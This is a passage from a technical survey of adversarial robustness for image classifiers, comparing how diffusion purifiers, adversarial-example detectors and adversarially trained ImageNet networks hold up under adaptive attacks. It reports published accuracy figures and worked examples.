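Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, averaging gradients over 20 random runs. They ran the standard version and the version for random defences, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. They measured robust accuracy on 512 images.

| Base classifier | Clean accuracy with DiffPure | Robust accuracy with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
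| WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 73.6% | 43.2% |

The ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly on its own, so DiffPure lowered its clean accuracy by around eight points. With DiffPure, it scored three points higher under attack than the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison, a difference within the margin of error for 512 images.

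These scores depend on whether the attacker had an accurate gradient. Differentiating through 150 denoising steps normally requires too much memory, because the network's internal values must be stored for every step. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which stores only the final image and computes the gradient while solving a second equation that retraces the denoising path. Memory use stays constant, but small numerical errors can make the retraced path drift from the real one, which makes the gradient wrong.

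### Better gradients

Lee and Kim measured how much the gradient method affects attacks on DiffPure, using CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their most controlled test used a version of DiffPure with no randomness in the denoising and few enough steps to compute the exact gradient. Accuracy under attack was 70.5% with the adjoint method and 36.0% with the exact gradient.

The usual random version had too many steps to compute gradients through, so they used a surrogate, a shorter process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the resulting adversarial images on the full defence.

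| Gradient used against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 100 | 74.4% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.9% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.1% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.8% |

The attack got stronger as the surrogate got closer to the real defence, so the defence's true accuracy under attack may be lower than 46.8%. Lee and Kim also found that plain PGD with averaged gradients worked better than AutoAttack, which left accuracy at 63.6% with the same 20-step surrogate.

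When re-evaluated on ImageNet, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 38.7% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, only two points below the original figure. This small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because memory limits restricted the attacker to at most ten denoising steps for a defence that takes 150, and the attack ran 20 PGD steps instead of the 200 used on CIFAR-10. Another ImageNet test used a shorter purifier that the attack could apparently differentiate through from start to finish. It kept 64.8% clean accuracy but only 19.8% robust accuracy. Shorter purifiers are also somewhat less robust in general, so the better gradient doesn't explain all of this difference.

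Lee and Kim also proposed their own defence, which purifies the image eight times in a row, with less noise in the early rounds. On ImageNet it scored 42.2% under attack and 70.7% on clean images. Each run takes 620 denoising steps, whereas the attacker's surrogate had only seven. The defence averages the predictions from ten runs, so labelling one image takes 6,200 passes through the diffusion model.

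A stronger attack cut that accuracy substantially. In an appendix, *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on what appears to be this defence, since its two accuracy figures match. The first took its gradients from a separate network and barely reduced accuracy, leaving it at 69%. The second ran 100 steps of PGD on 64 images that the system had classified correctly. After the first 50 steps, the system classified 28.1% of them correctly on average. Multiplying that by the clean accuracy of 70.7% gives a robust accuracy of 19.9%.

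With 64 images, the margin of error is about eight points either way. The budget was probably 8/255, as in the first attack, so some of the fall from 42.2% may come from a larger budget rather than better gradients. The attack took two days on two data-centre graphics cards, which helps explain why few groups have run a similar one on ImageNet.

Other researchers made it practical to compute exact gradients through longer processes. *DiffAttack* (2023) splits the denoising into segments and differentiates through them one at a time. It also adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images away from their normal path, so the attack doesn't rely only on the weak signal from the final classification. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate images and recomputes the rest when needed. Against attacks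 with exact gradients, DiffPure and a related purifier, GDMP, both did worse than their designers had claimed.

### Random runs with different weaknesses

Much of DiffPure's measured robustness depends on its randomness. In Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it scored 70.6% with random denoising steps and 39.9% with deterministic ones. The randomness may protect the classifier, or it may only make the attacker's gradient too noisy to be useful.

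Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* that EOT, the standard remedy for noise, can mislead the attacker because it averages gradients over random runs. EOT works well if all the runs share a weakness. But suppose that raising a pixel value increases the loss by 1 in six runs out of ten, while lowering it increases the loss by 2 in the other four. The average gradient is (6 × 1 − 4 × 2)/10 = −0.2, so EOT lowers the value, which helps the attack in only four runs, although raising it would have helped in six.

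The 2024 attack DiffHammer estimates which runs a single change to the image could fool together and gives those runs more weight. To save time, it combines the classifier's gradients from all ten runs and backpropagates through the diffusion model only once, using the run that best represents the others.

DiffPure was tested on 256 images from ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and each attacked image was submitted ten times.

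| Attack on DiffPure | Average accuracy over ten submissions | Images classified correctly all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| BPDA | 59.0% | 50.8% |
| PGD, averaged gradients | 54.3% | 46.9% |
| DiffAttack | 53.1% | 46.1% |
| DiffHammer | 38.4% | 31.3% |

DiffHammer lowered average accuracy by 16 points more than PGD did, and typically needed only 10 to 30 steps. If DiffPure lost the same proportion of its clean accuracy on full ImageNet as on the ten easy classes, Lee and Kim's 38.7% would fall to about 28%. The true figure is probably lower, because full ImageNet should be harder to defend. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets almost every image wrong under a white-box attack at this budget, so even 20% would be a real improvement over the classifier alone.

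### Submitting the same image again

If a randomised defence classifies an attacked image correctly 80% of the time, a single test will usually count the defence as robust on that image. But the chance that it classifies the image correctly ten times in a row is only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The last column of the table therefore matters when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success, as in getting past a face check. If the attacker has only one attempt, average accuracy is the right measure.

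The defender could derive the random numbers from the image and a secret key, so the same image always gets the same answer. This wouldn't help much, because the attacker could change one pixel by one level and get new random numbers.

The ten-submission measure also counts mistakes not caused by an attack. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure averaged 91.0% accuracy on clean images but classified only 76.6% of them correctly all ten times. Under DiffHammer at ε = 8/255, the figures were 42.5% and 22.7%. A fair comparison with a deterministic defence should therefore report both measures, with and without an attack.

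Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the high scores of diffusion purifiers to the same two errors: inaccurate gradients and tests that purify each attacked image only once. They conclude that the defence "collapses" when an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions. They also argue that the attacks work mainly by steering the diffusion model rather than by fooling the classifier directly. The diffusion model is a neural network too, and a small change to its input can make it generate an image of the wrong class. This undermines the idea that purification returns an attacked image to the distribution of natural ones.

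DiffBreak also includes an attack that makes smooth, broad changes to the image instead of fine-grained ones. Diffusion models are good at removing fine-grained noise but tend to keep smooth variation, because natural images contain plenty of it. *TARO* (2026) ran this attack on CIFAR-10 against a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a purifier that denoises in one step. Both fell to 0.0%. The attack limits how different the image looks, not how far each pixel value moves, so these results aren't comparable with the figures for a fixed ε. They do show that a purifier's robustness to small pixel changes may not extend to other changes that people would hardly notice.

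### Denoised smoothing and its guarantee

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies so far, but randomised smoothing guarantees a minimum accuracy against every attack within a certain distance, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, no change of total size less than

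R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images. Denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy before classifying it, and the guarantee still holds because it allows any processing after the noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, with one denoising step per copy, and a large modern classifier. This certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

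With σ = 0.25, for example, a radius of 0.5 requires a p of at least 97.7%. The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. To be 99.9% confident that p is high enough, they need about 300 copies that all get the same label, or more if some disagree. Published certificates commonly use 10,000 or more copies per image, and each copy takes one pass through the diffusion model and one through the classifier. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so a service that classifies a single noisy copy to save time doesn't get it.

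A radius of 0.5 is also very small compared with the budgets in the attack tests. Within it, an attacker can change about 250 of the image's 150,528 values by 8 levels each, or every value by a third of one level. An attack at ε = 4/255 can have a length of 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. With 10,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Covering 6.1 would therefore take a σ of nearly 500 levels, which would leave no recognisable picture. So the 71% certified accuracy doesn't contradict low accuracy at 4/255, or the 0.0% that TARO measured for one-step denoising on CIFAR-10.

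### Purifiers since 2025

Newer purifiers differ from earlier ones mainly in how much noise they add and how they remove it. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adjusts the noise to each image, so that images needing less cleaning keep more detail. Its ImageNet tests follow Lee and Kim, using 20 steps of PGD with surrogate gradients. The attack accounts for the noise adjustment, but it shares the weakness that probably made DiffPure look stronger on ImageNet than it was.

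*NADD* (2026) also follows the 2023 recommendations, averaging over 20 random runs and testing 512 images. With so few images, the margin of error is as large as many of the gaps between published purifiers. DiffHammer beat this kind of averaging by 16 points on ImageNette, so the ranking of newer purifiers could easily change under a stronger attack.

*TARO* also tests its purifier against DiffBreak's smooth changes. The purifier kept substantial accuracy where the two older methods fell to zero, both when the attack targeted it directly and when the attacker prepared the images on DiffPure. But these tests used CIFAR-10, where exact gradients and repeated runs take much less compute than on ImageNet.

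## Detecting tampering by attacking the incoming image

A detector decides whether to trust the classifier's label but doesn't change it. Early detectors did poorly, even though detection sounds easier than recovering the right label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes how to bypass ten of them, many of which missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) then proposed a test based on counter-samples. Its detector attacks every incoming image and counts the steps needed to change the label. If the label changes within a few steps, the image is probably untouched.

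On ImageNet, the detector caught about half of the adversarial examples that its designers built to evade it, but it also flagged a fifth of clean images. A simpler attack later reduced the detection rate to zero.

### What the detector measures

Ordinary photographs have two properties that seem to conflict. An attack can change their label with a tiny, well-aimed change, yet much stronger random noise hardly ever does. Yu and colleagues check for both properties with three tests:

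1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (about 26 pixel levels) and compute Δ = Σ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(x + noise)|, the total change in the class probabilities.
2. Choose a wrong class at random, attack the image towards it, and count the steps until the label changes.
3. Attack the image away from its current label, towards no class in particular, and count the steps again.

The detector flags an image if any of the three numbers is above its threshold. It needs only the step counts, so it never classifies the counter-samples. On ImageNet, both attacks can change each pixel value by at most 0.03, about 8 levels. The first attack stops after 200 steps and the second after 1,000.

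Suppose noise lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises "wolf" by the same amount. Δ is then 0.10, and the image probably passes. If "dog" falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and "wolf" rises from 0.40 to 0.80, Δ is 0.80, which suggests tampering.

A photograph can pass both kinds of test because it has so many pixel values. If a flat decision boundary lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.3 from the image, an attack can reach it with a change of length 0.3 by moving the image straight towards it. The noise has a total length of about 39 (0.1 × √150,528), but only its component towards the boundary matters. That component has a standard deviation of 0.1, so noise crosses the boundary about once in 700 tries.

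### Why the tests pull an attacker in opposite directions

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image just past the decision boundary. The detector can change the label again in a few steps, so the image passes the step tests. But it often fails the noise test, because noise pushes it back across the boundary. An attacker who knows this can use EOT to average over the noise and push the image further into the wrong class. The image then withstands noise, but the detector needs many steps to change its label.

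Yu and colleagues observed this trade-off on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-101. When the attack included a term for the noise test, Δ reached the range for natural images after about 100 attack steps. At almost the same point, the number of steps needed to reach a random class began to rise above the range for natural images. After 400 attack steps, the middle 40% of these step counts for attacked images hardly overlapped with the middle 40% for natural images.

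### The designers' own adaptive attack

To evade all three tests at once, Yu and colleagues minimised a loss with four parts:

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄.

L₁ makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class, the target class. The desired output is the original image's probabilities with those of the correct class and the target class swapped, so that the classifier isn't suspiciously confident. L₂ is the average change in the probabilities under noise. L₃ is low if a single gradient step towards a random other class comes close to changing the label, and L₄ is low if a single step away from the target class does. They set λ to 2 on ImageNet so that the attack would fool the classifier almost every time.

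The perturbation budget was ε = 0.1, or 25.5/255, which often leaves visible distortion. The table gives detection rates, with 20% false positives allowed, for the version of the attack that uses cross-entropy loss at three learning rates (the attacker's step sizes).

| Attacked ImageNet images flagged | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.03 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test alone | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
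| Steps to a random class alone | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Steps to any class alone | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All three tests | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

A detector that flagged images at random would catch 20% of attacked images, so the 6.6% means the attacked images scored as more natural on the noise test than real photographs did. The first two tests make up for each other's weaknesses. The third contributed nothing here, although it takes about 4.5 of the 5 seconds needed to check a clean image. Yu and colleagues keep it because it helps against attacks that don't aim for a particular class.

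The lowest detection rate for the full detector was therefore 49%. With false positives limited to 10%, it fell to 26.4%. With a smaller attack budget of 0.03, the lowest rates were 57.1% and 41.8%, respectively.

Unusually, Yu and colleagues expect their method to work better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise only a tenth as strong as their ImageNet network did, and images with fewer pixels tend to lie further from the decision boundary. Their lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 37.4% at a 20% false-positive rate, and they advise against using the detector on such data.

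### A million uploads

Suppose a website receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial, and uses the detector at the setting with 20% false positives.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 49 | 51 | 100 |
| Clean | 199,980 | 799,920 | 999,900 |
| Total | 200,029 | 799,971 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flagged image in 4,100 is adversarial. A person who checked each flagged image for ten seconds would take 556 hours to find 49 attacks. Passing the test isn't very reassuring either, since about one in 15,700 of the images that pass is adversarial, compared with one in 10,000 of all uploads. Checking all the uploads one after another, at five seconds per image, would take 58 days.

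The stricter setting doesn't help much. It catches 26 attacks and produces 99,990 false alarms, so about one in 3,800 flagged images is adversarial. For half of the flagged images to be adversarial, the looser setting would have to catch the same 49 attacks with a false positive rate of about 0.005%, one four-thousandth of its actual rate.

Most alarms would be false even if attackers didn't know about the detector. At ε = 0.03 and a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught at least 97.6% of such attackers' images. On the same million uploads, that would mean 98 attacks among roughly 50,000 alarms. Such a detector might be useful for choosing images for a second, more expensive check, but a service that rejected every flagged image would turn away tens of thousands of innocent users.

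### How a simpler attack defeated it

Tramèr and colleagues broke this detector and twelve other defences in 2020. They doubted that anyone could minimise four competing terms at once, especially with a weight on only one. They suspected that L₁ dominated and the other three barely affected the final image.

They also noticed that in one of the original tests, attacks using cross-entropy loss got past the detector 8.5% of the time, while attacks using a margin loss, which compares raw class scores, succeeded over 32% of the time. These two losses usually give results within a few points of each other. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that its version of PGD moved along the raw gradient instead of taking the gradient's sign. Yu and colleagues told them this was intentional.

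The missing sign matters even more in the detector, which uses the number of steps as a measure of distance to the boundary. That makes sense for signed steps, which are all the same size, but not for raw gradient steps. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can have a length near 1 when two classes are almost tied, but 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident. One step can therefore be 100,000 times as long as another, so the count partly measures confidence instead of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with signed steps, but they leave this as an open question.

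Their own attack doesn't combine the tests into a single loss. It works as follows:

1. Run 100 steps of ordinary signed PGD to get an adversarial image x′ that the classifier confidently mislabels.
2. Consider the blends αx′ + (1 − α)x, which run in a straight line from the original image x to x′.
3. Run the detector on the halfway blend. If noise barely changes its scores but the label takes too many steps to change, move towards x. If the label changes quickly but the scores are too sensitive to noise, move towards x′.
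4. Keep halving the interval until a blend passes both kinds of test. If a blend fails both, start again with a new x′.

Suppose the boundary is flat again, and an image passes the noise test if it is at least 0.2 from the boundary and the step tests if it is at most 0.5 away. The original is 0.3 away on the correct side, and x′ is 3 away on the wrong side. The blend with α = 0.5 is 1.35 past the boundary, which is too far. At α = 0.25 it is 0.525 past, still slightly too far, and at α = 0.125 it is 0.11 past, which is too close. At α = 0.1875 it is 0.32 past and evades the detector.

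The tests conflict only if the attacker goes too far in either direction. To let most clean photographs through, the detector has to accept a range of distances, and a misclassified image can fall within that range. Real decision boundaries are curved, so a suitable blend isn't guaranteed, but the search nearly always found one. With the original attack budgets, it reduced accuracy to below 1% on ImageNet and to 0% on CIFAR-10, and none of the attacks were detected. In the example of a million uploads, the website would still get about 200,000 false alarms but would no longer catch any of the 100 attacks.

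### Detectors that use noise or cleaned copies

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's *The Odds are Odd*, also from 2019, uses only noise. Their detector compares the predicted class's lead over every other class before and after adding noise, and flags the image if the average lead shrinks too much. For example, it would pass a clean photograph whose lead falls from 5 to 4 but flag an attacked image whose lead falls from 9 to 3.

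Standard attacks fail this test for different reasons. PGD produces an unusually large lead, so noise can reduce it by more. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change leave the image so close to the boundary that noise often reverses the lead. Averaging PGD over the noise prevents these reversals but still produces an unusually large lead, which is why the designers' own adaptive attack seldom succeeded.

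Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image from another class and altered the attacked image until its class scores matched those of the clean one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%, the detector flagged only 17% of these images. A version with ten sources of noise flagged 10%, because combining more tests meant relaxing each threshold to keep false positives down. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching loss over the noise, detection fell to 0%.

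They attacked this detector only on CIFAR-10. The closest ImageNet result is for Yu and colleagues' noise test, which uses probabilities instead of raw scores. On its own, that test caught as few as 6.6% of adaptive attacks.

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi published in 2018, compares the image with cleaned copies of itself. One copy has fewer colour levels, and the other two go through different smoothing filters. The detector adds up the changes in the class probabilities for each copy and flags the image if the largest total is too high. Yu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, allowing 10% false positives:

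| Attacked images flagged by feature squeezing | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware, ε = 0.03 | 75.8% | 33.6% |
| Attacker unaware, ε = 0.1 | 67.2% | 2.0% |
| Attacker aware, ε = 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The aware attacker adds the three probability changes to the loss and uses BPDA for two of the three cleaning steps. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, so they had a reason to make feature squeezing look weak. But Tramèr and colleagues found weaknesses in Yu and colleagues' attack code that would have made feature squeezing look stronger, so the near-zero detection rates are believable.

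### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector can always be turned into a good classifier. In his definition, a system with a detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and if it either flags or correctly labels every version within ε. From such a system, he builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2:

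1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it flags the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on a photograph of a dog at 8/255, and an attacker changes each pixel value by up to 4 levels. If the detector flags the result, the classifier searches within another 4 levels for an image the detector accepts. The search is certain to succeed because the original photograph is in that range. It may find a different image first, but that image is still within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images it labels correctly, so the answer is "dog".

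Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The search in step 2 makes this classifier impractical. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, each with up to nine possible settings within 4 levels of its current value, so the number of candidates has more than 143,000 digits. A gradient search could miss the acceptable images, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

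The main objection to drawing practical conclusions from the theorem is that the search is slow. An impractically slow robust classifier might be much easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether it is, but he thinks it unlikely. The construction uses the detector as it is and needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by data than by computation. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can produce a model that classifies every attacked training image correctly but does much worse on new ones.

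The theorem therefore gives a quick check on claims about detectors. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at the time, so the detector's designers would have to explain the 11-point gain.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best then available. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. On ImageNet, an early detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel implied at least 76% accuracy at 5/255, while the best classifier he compared it with reached 30%. For attacks with a Euclidean length of 0.5, feature squeezing implied at least 67%, while the best classifier reached 54%.

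Yu and colleagues' detector had an implied accuracy of 7% at 13/255, only two points above the benchmark's 5%. The 7% is low because Tramèr assumed that the errors never overlap, so he subtracted the classifier's own errors (about 22%), the false positives (20%) and the missed attacks (51%) from 100%. If the errors were independent, the implied accuracy would be 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.49, or 31%, which is much harder to believe.

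Passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed, with at least 66% against a benchmark of 79%, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of the incoming image and flags it if any image there gets a different label. Yu and colleagues do the opposite and flag images whose labels are hard to change. The methods differ because they use different base classifiers. A robust classifier gives the same label to every image near most clean photographs, while an ordinary one has adversarial examples close to nearly every photograph.

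Defences with mathematical guarantees follow the predicted relationship closely. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255. When both perturbation limits are doubled, the guaranteed accuracy is 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

### Detectors since 2025

Researchers now widely accept that they must test detectors against attackers who know about them. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector may do well against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the loss. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026), whose detector measures how sharply pixel values change across the image, concedes that an attacker can bring an adversarial image's score close to that of a clean image, though the attacker would have to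 accept a lower success rate or use a larger budget.

Many of the high detection rates still come from fixed attacks. *FeatureLens* (2025) trains small classifiers on image features and tests them on three standard attacks and on DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial images made from ImageNet. Half of the images in the standard-attack tests were adversarial, so accuracy on them gives little idea of how many false alarms a website would get if only one upload in 10,000 were adversarial.

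Other groups have tested on ImageNet and tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the detector, but their adaptive results come from smaller images. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a network. It covers ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, but its results for adaptive attacks are on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110. Those attacks were BPDA and Orthogonal-PGD, a version of PGD designed to fool the classifier and the detector without one goal undoing the other. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also includes an adaptive test, but its largest dataset is TinyImageNet, and its standard detectors train on examples of the same attack they must later detect.

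In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) compare the incoming image with a counter-sample made by rounding its pixel values. They turn each value into a whole number and move it to the next prime below or above, depending on a secret bit, so 0.38 becomes 38 and then either 37 or 41. The detector finds reference images close to the incoming image in the classifier's internal features, does the same for the counter-sample, and checks whether the two groups have a similar structure. Kaul and colleagues also tested the detector on ImageNet, but their main results are for CIFAR-10, where it told clean images from attacked ones with over 95% accuracy for 12 of 13 fixed attacks.

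When the attacker knew the method but not the secret bits, detection accuracy was 84–90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. Keeping the bits secret is reasonable, since a defender can easily replace them. But "provable" overstates the theorem, because its lower bound on the difference between the two groups is above zero only if the gap between the attacked image's nearer and more distant neighbours is large enough. An attacker can try to create an image without such a gap, and the drop in accuracy under the adaptive attack suggests that informed attackers can at least partly hide the difference.

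*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tests images in batches rather than one at a time. It compares each incoming batch with a set of clean images, using the spread of the classifier's internal features and how those features change when noise is added. It limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it detected nearly every batch of 50 adversarial images at ε = 4/255 or more.

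Zhou and colleagues' adaptive results are for CIFAR-10, where the attacker tried both to fool the classifier and to keep the batch looking normal. The detection rate fell from 100% to 81.8% for batches of ten but stayed at 100% for batches of 30. The attack added the two goals together in a single loss, the same approach that had made Yu and colleagues' detector look stronger than it was.

Mixing in clean images also weakens the test. It detected 35% of CIFAR-10 batches of 50 that contained ten adversarial images, even without an adaptive attack. A website that split its million uploads into 20,000 batches would get about 1,000 false alarms. If the 100 adversarial images arrived at random times, most affected batches would contain only one, and the detector would flag them hardly more often than clean batches. It would do much better if an attacker sent all 100 in a row, since they would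 fill at least one whole batch.

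## What robust training reaches on ImageNet, and what a counter-sample adds

Another way to make a classifier withstand white-box attacks is to train a more robust network. The best adversarially trained network keeps 71% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. The highest accuracy for a counter-sample defence at that budget is MAC's 47.6% with CLIP, under an attack that did not account for MAC. The two approaches could be combined, but nobody appears to have shown that a counter-sample improves a robustly trained ImageNet network.

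### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low on the worst version of each image within the budget:

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. For each batch, the program runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the attacked images, and adjusts the weights to lower it. It has to run the attack again for every batch because the weights change after each one.

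In the earlier two-pixel example, an image scored 0.4, and an attacker with a budget of 0.125 lowered the score to −0.1. Adversarial training uses the loss at −0.1, which is 0.74, rather than the loss at 0.4, which is 0.51, so it adjusts the weights more than ordinary training would.

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. Training on ImageNet for 300 epochs processes 384 million images, with one forward and backward pass for each, and a three-step attack raises the total to about 1.5 billion. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a slowdown of 3 to 30 times over ordinary training. Kulkarni and Weng give 150 to 200 times for TRADES, which probably reflects more than the attack steps.

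Wang and colleagues' method, AdvXL, saves most of this computation by training first on small pictures with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. In a test on a medium-sized network, shrinking the pictures from 224 to 112 pixels across cut the computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD by only two points. The short final stage raised that accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%.

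AdvXL can also learn from web pictures that have captions instead of class labels. It uses CLIP's text encoder to turn each caption into a target for the image network. Large networks need more pictures than ImageNet contains. With ImageNet alone, a larger network was no more robust than a smaller one (54.8% against 55.0% under PGD). When both also trained on a set of 13 million pictures, the larger one reached 60.5% and the smaller one 58.3%.

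### The record since 2020

These are some of the leading results under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255:

| Year | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ResNet-50 | 26 million | 64.1% | 34.6% |
| 2023 | ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 197 million | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 2024 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 197 million | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| 2024 | ViT-g/14 with AdvXL | 1,013 million | 83.9% | 71.0% |

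Progress between 2020 and 2023 came partly from better training recipes. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.6%. A month later, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a lower figure, 38.6%, as a new record, using only ten passes over the training data.

The AdvXL network trained on DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web pictures, and its training took about 15 times as much computation as that of the previous best network. Wang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 images, so the margin of error on its accuracy under attack is a little over one percentage point. AutoAttack is a suitable test because the network runs no optimisation at test time, though a stronger attack might lower the accuracy somewhat. No higher figure appears to have been published since.

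The record on RobustBench, the official leaderboard, is lower than AdvXL's 71.0%, which was evidently missing when Bunzel (2026) examined the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench*. The newest of those networks dated from 2024, and the top entry was Swin-L with MeanSparse, a modification made after training.

Robust versions of CLIP have improved too. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trained CLIP adversarially from the start on web-scale data, instead of fine-tuning an ordinary version, and reported about 20% better robustness on ImageNet than the best earlier models. The fine-tuned versions that TTC beat are therefore a weak standard for judging CLIP counterattacks. Among fine-tuned versions, those trained against attacks of size 4/255 withstood attacks of that size better than those trained against smaller ones, according to *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics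 for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026).

### The remaining price

The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 91.0% of clean images right. AdvXL's largest network is 7 points behind, and the leaderboard's top entry is 12 points behind. Differences in network design account for part of these gaps. The 30 robust networks scored 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same design, ranging from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 higher. Bunzel used older published weights for some of the ordinary networks, although better-trained ones exist, so the true average loss in accuracy is probably somewhat larger.

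Robust training now reduces clean accuracy less than it used to. The average clean accuracy of new robust networks on the leaderboard rose from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary classifier barely improved.

Even a very robust network can label unusual images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used a generative model to make 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks in the study matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one network in each disagreeing pair could match any given answer. A better comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed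 with one another 81.3% of the time. High accuracy at 4/255 means that small changes to an image rarely alter the label, but it doesn't mean that the network categorizes images as people do.

### Adding a counter-sample to a robust network

Testing whether a counter-sample helps a robust network requires attacking the two together, and nobody appears to have done this on ImageNet for any of the counter-samples in the earlier sections. The hedge defence of Wu and colleagues and the method of Mao and colleagues gained about 3 to 5 points on robust ImageNet networks, and TTC gained 3 to 17 points on fine-tuned versions of CLIP, but these gains were all measured against attacks that did not take the defence into account. Alfarra and colleagues added their anti-adversary layer to robust networks only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Bokobza and Mirsky compared their defence with a robust ImageNet network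 but did not report combining them.

Kulkarni and Weng's work on neuron masking, the defence described earlier that switches off some of the network's internal units, comes closest to a proper test. On ImageNet, the defence mainly keeps the 750 of 2,048 units in a late layer that matter most for the predicted label. They ranked the units by switching off each one in turn and measuring how much the class scores changed.

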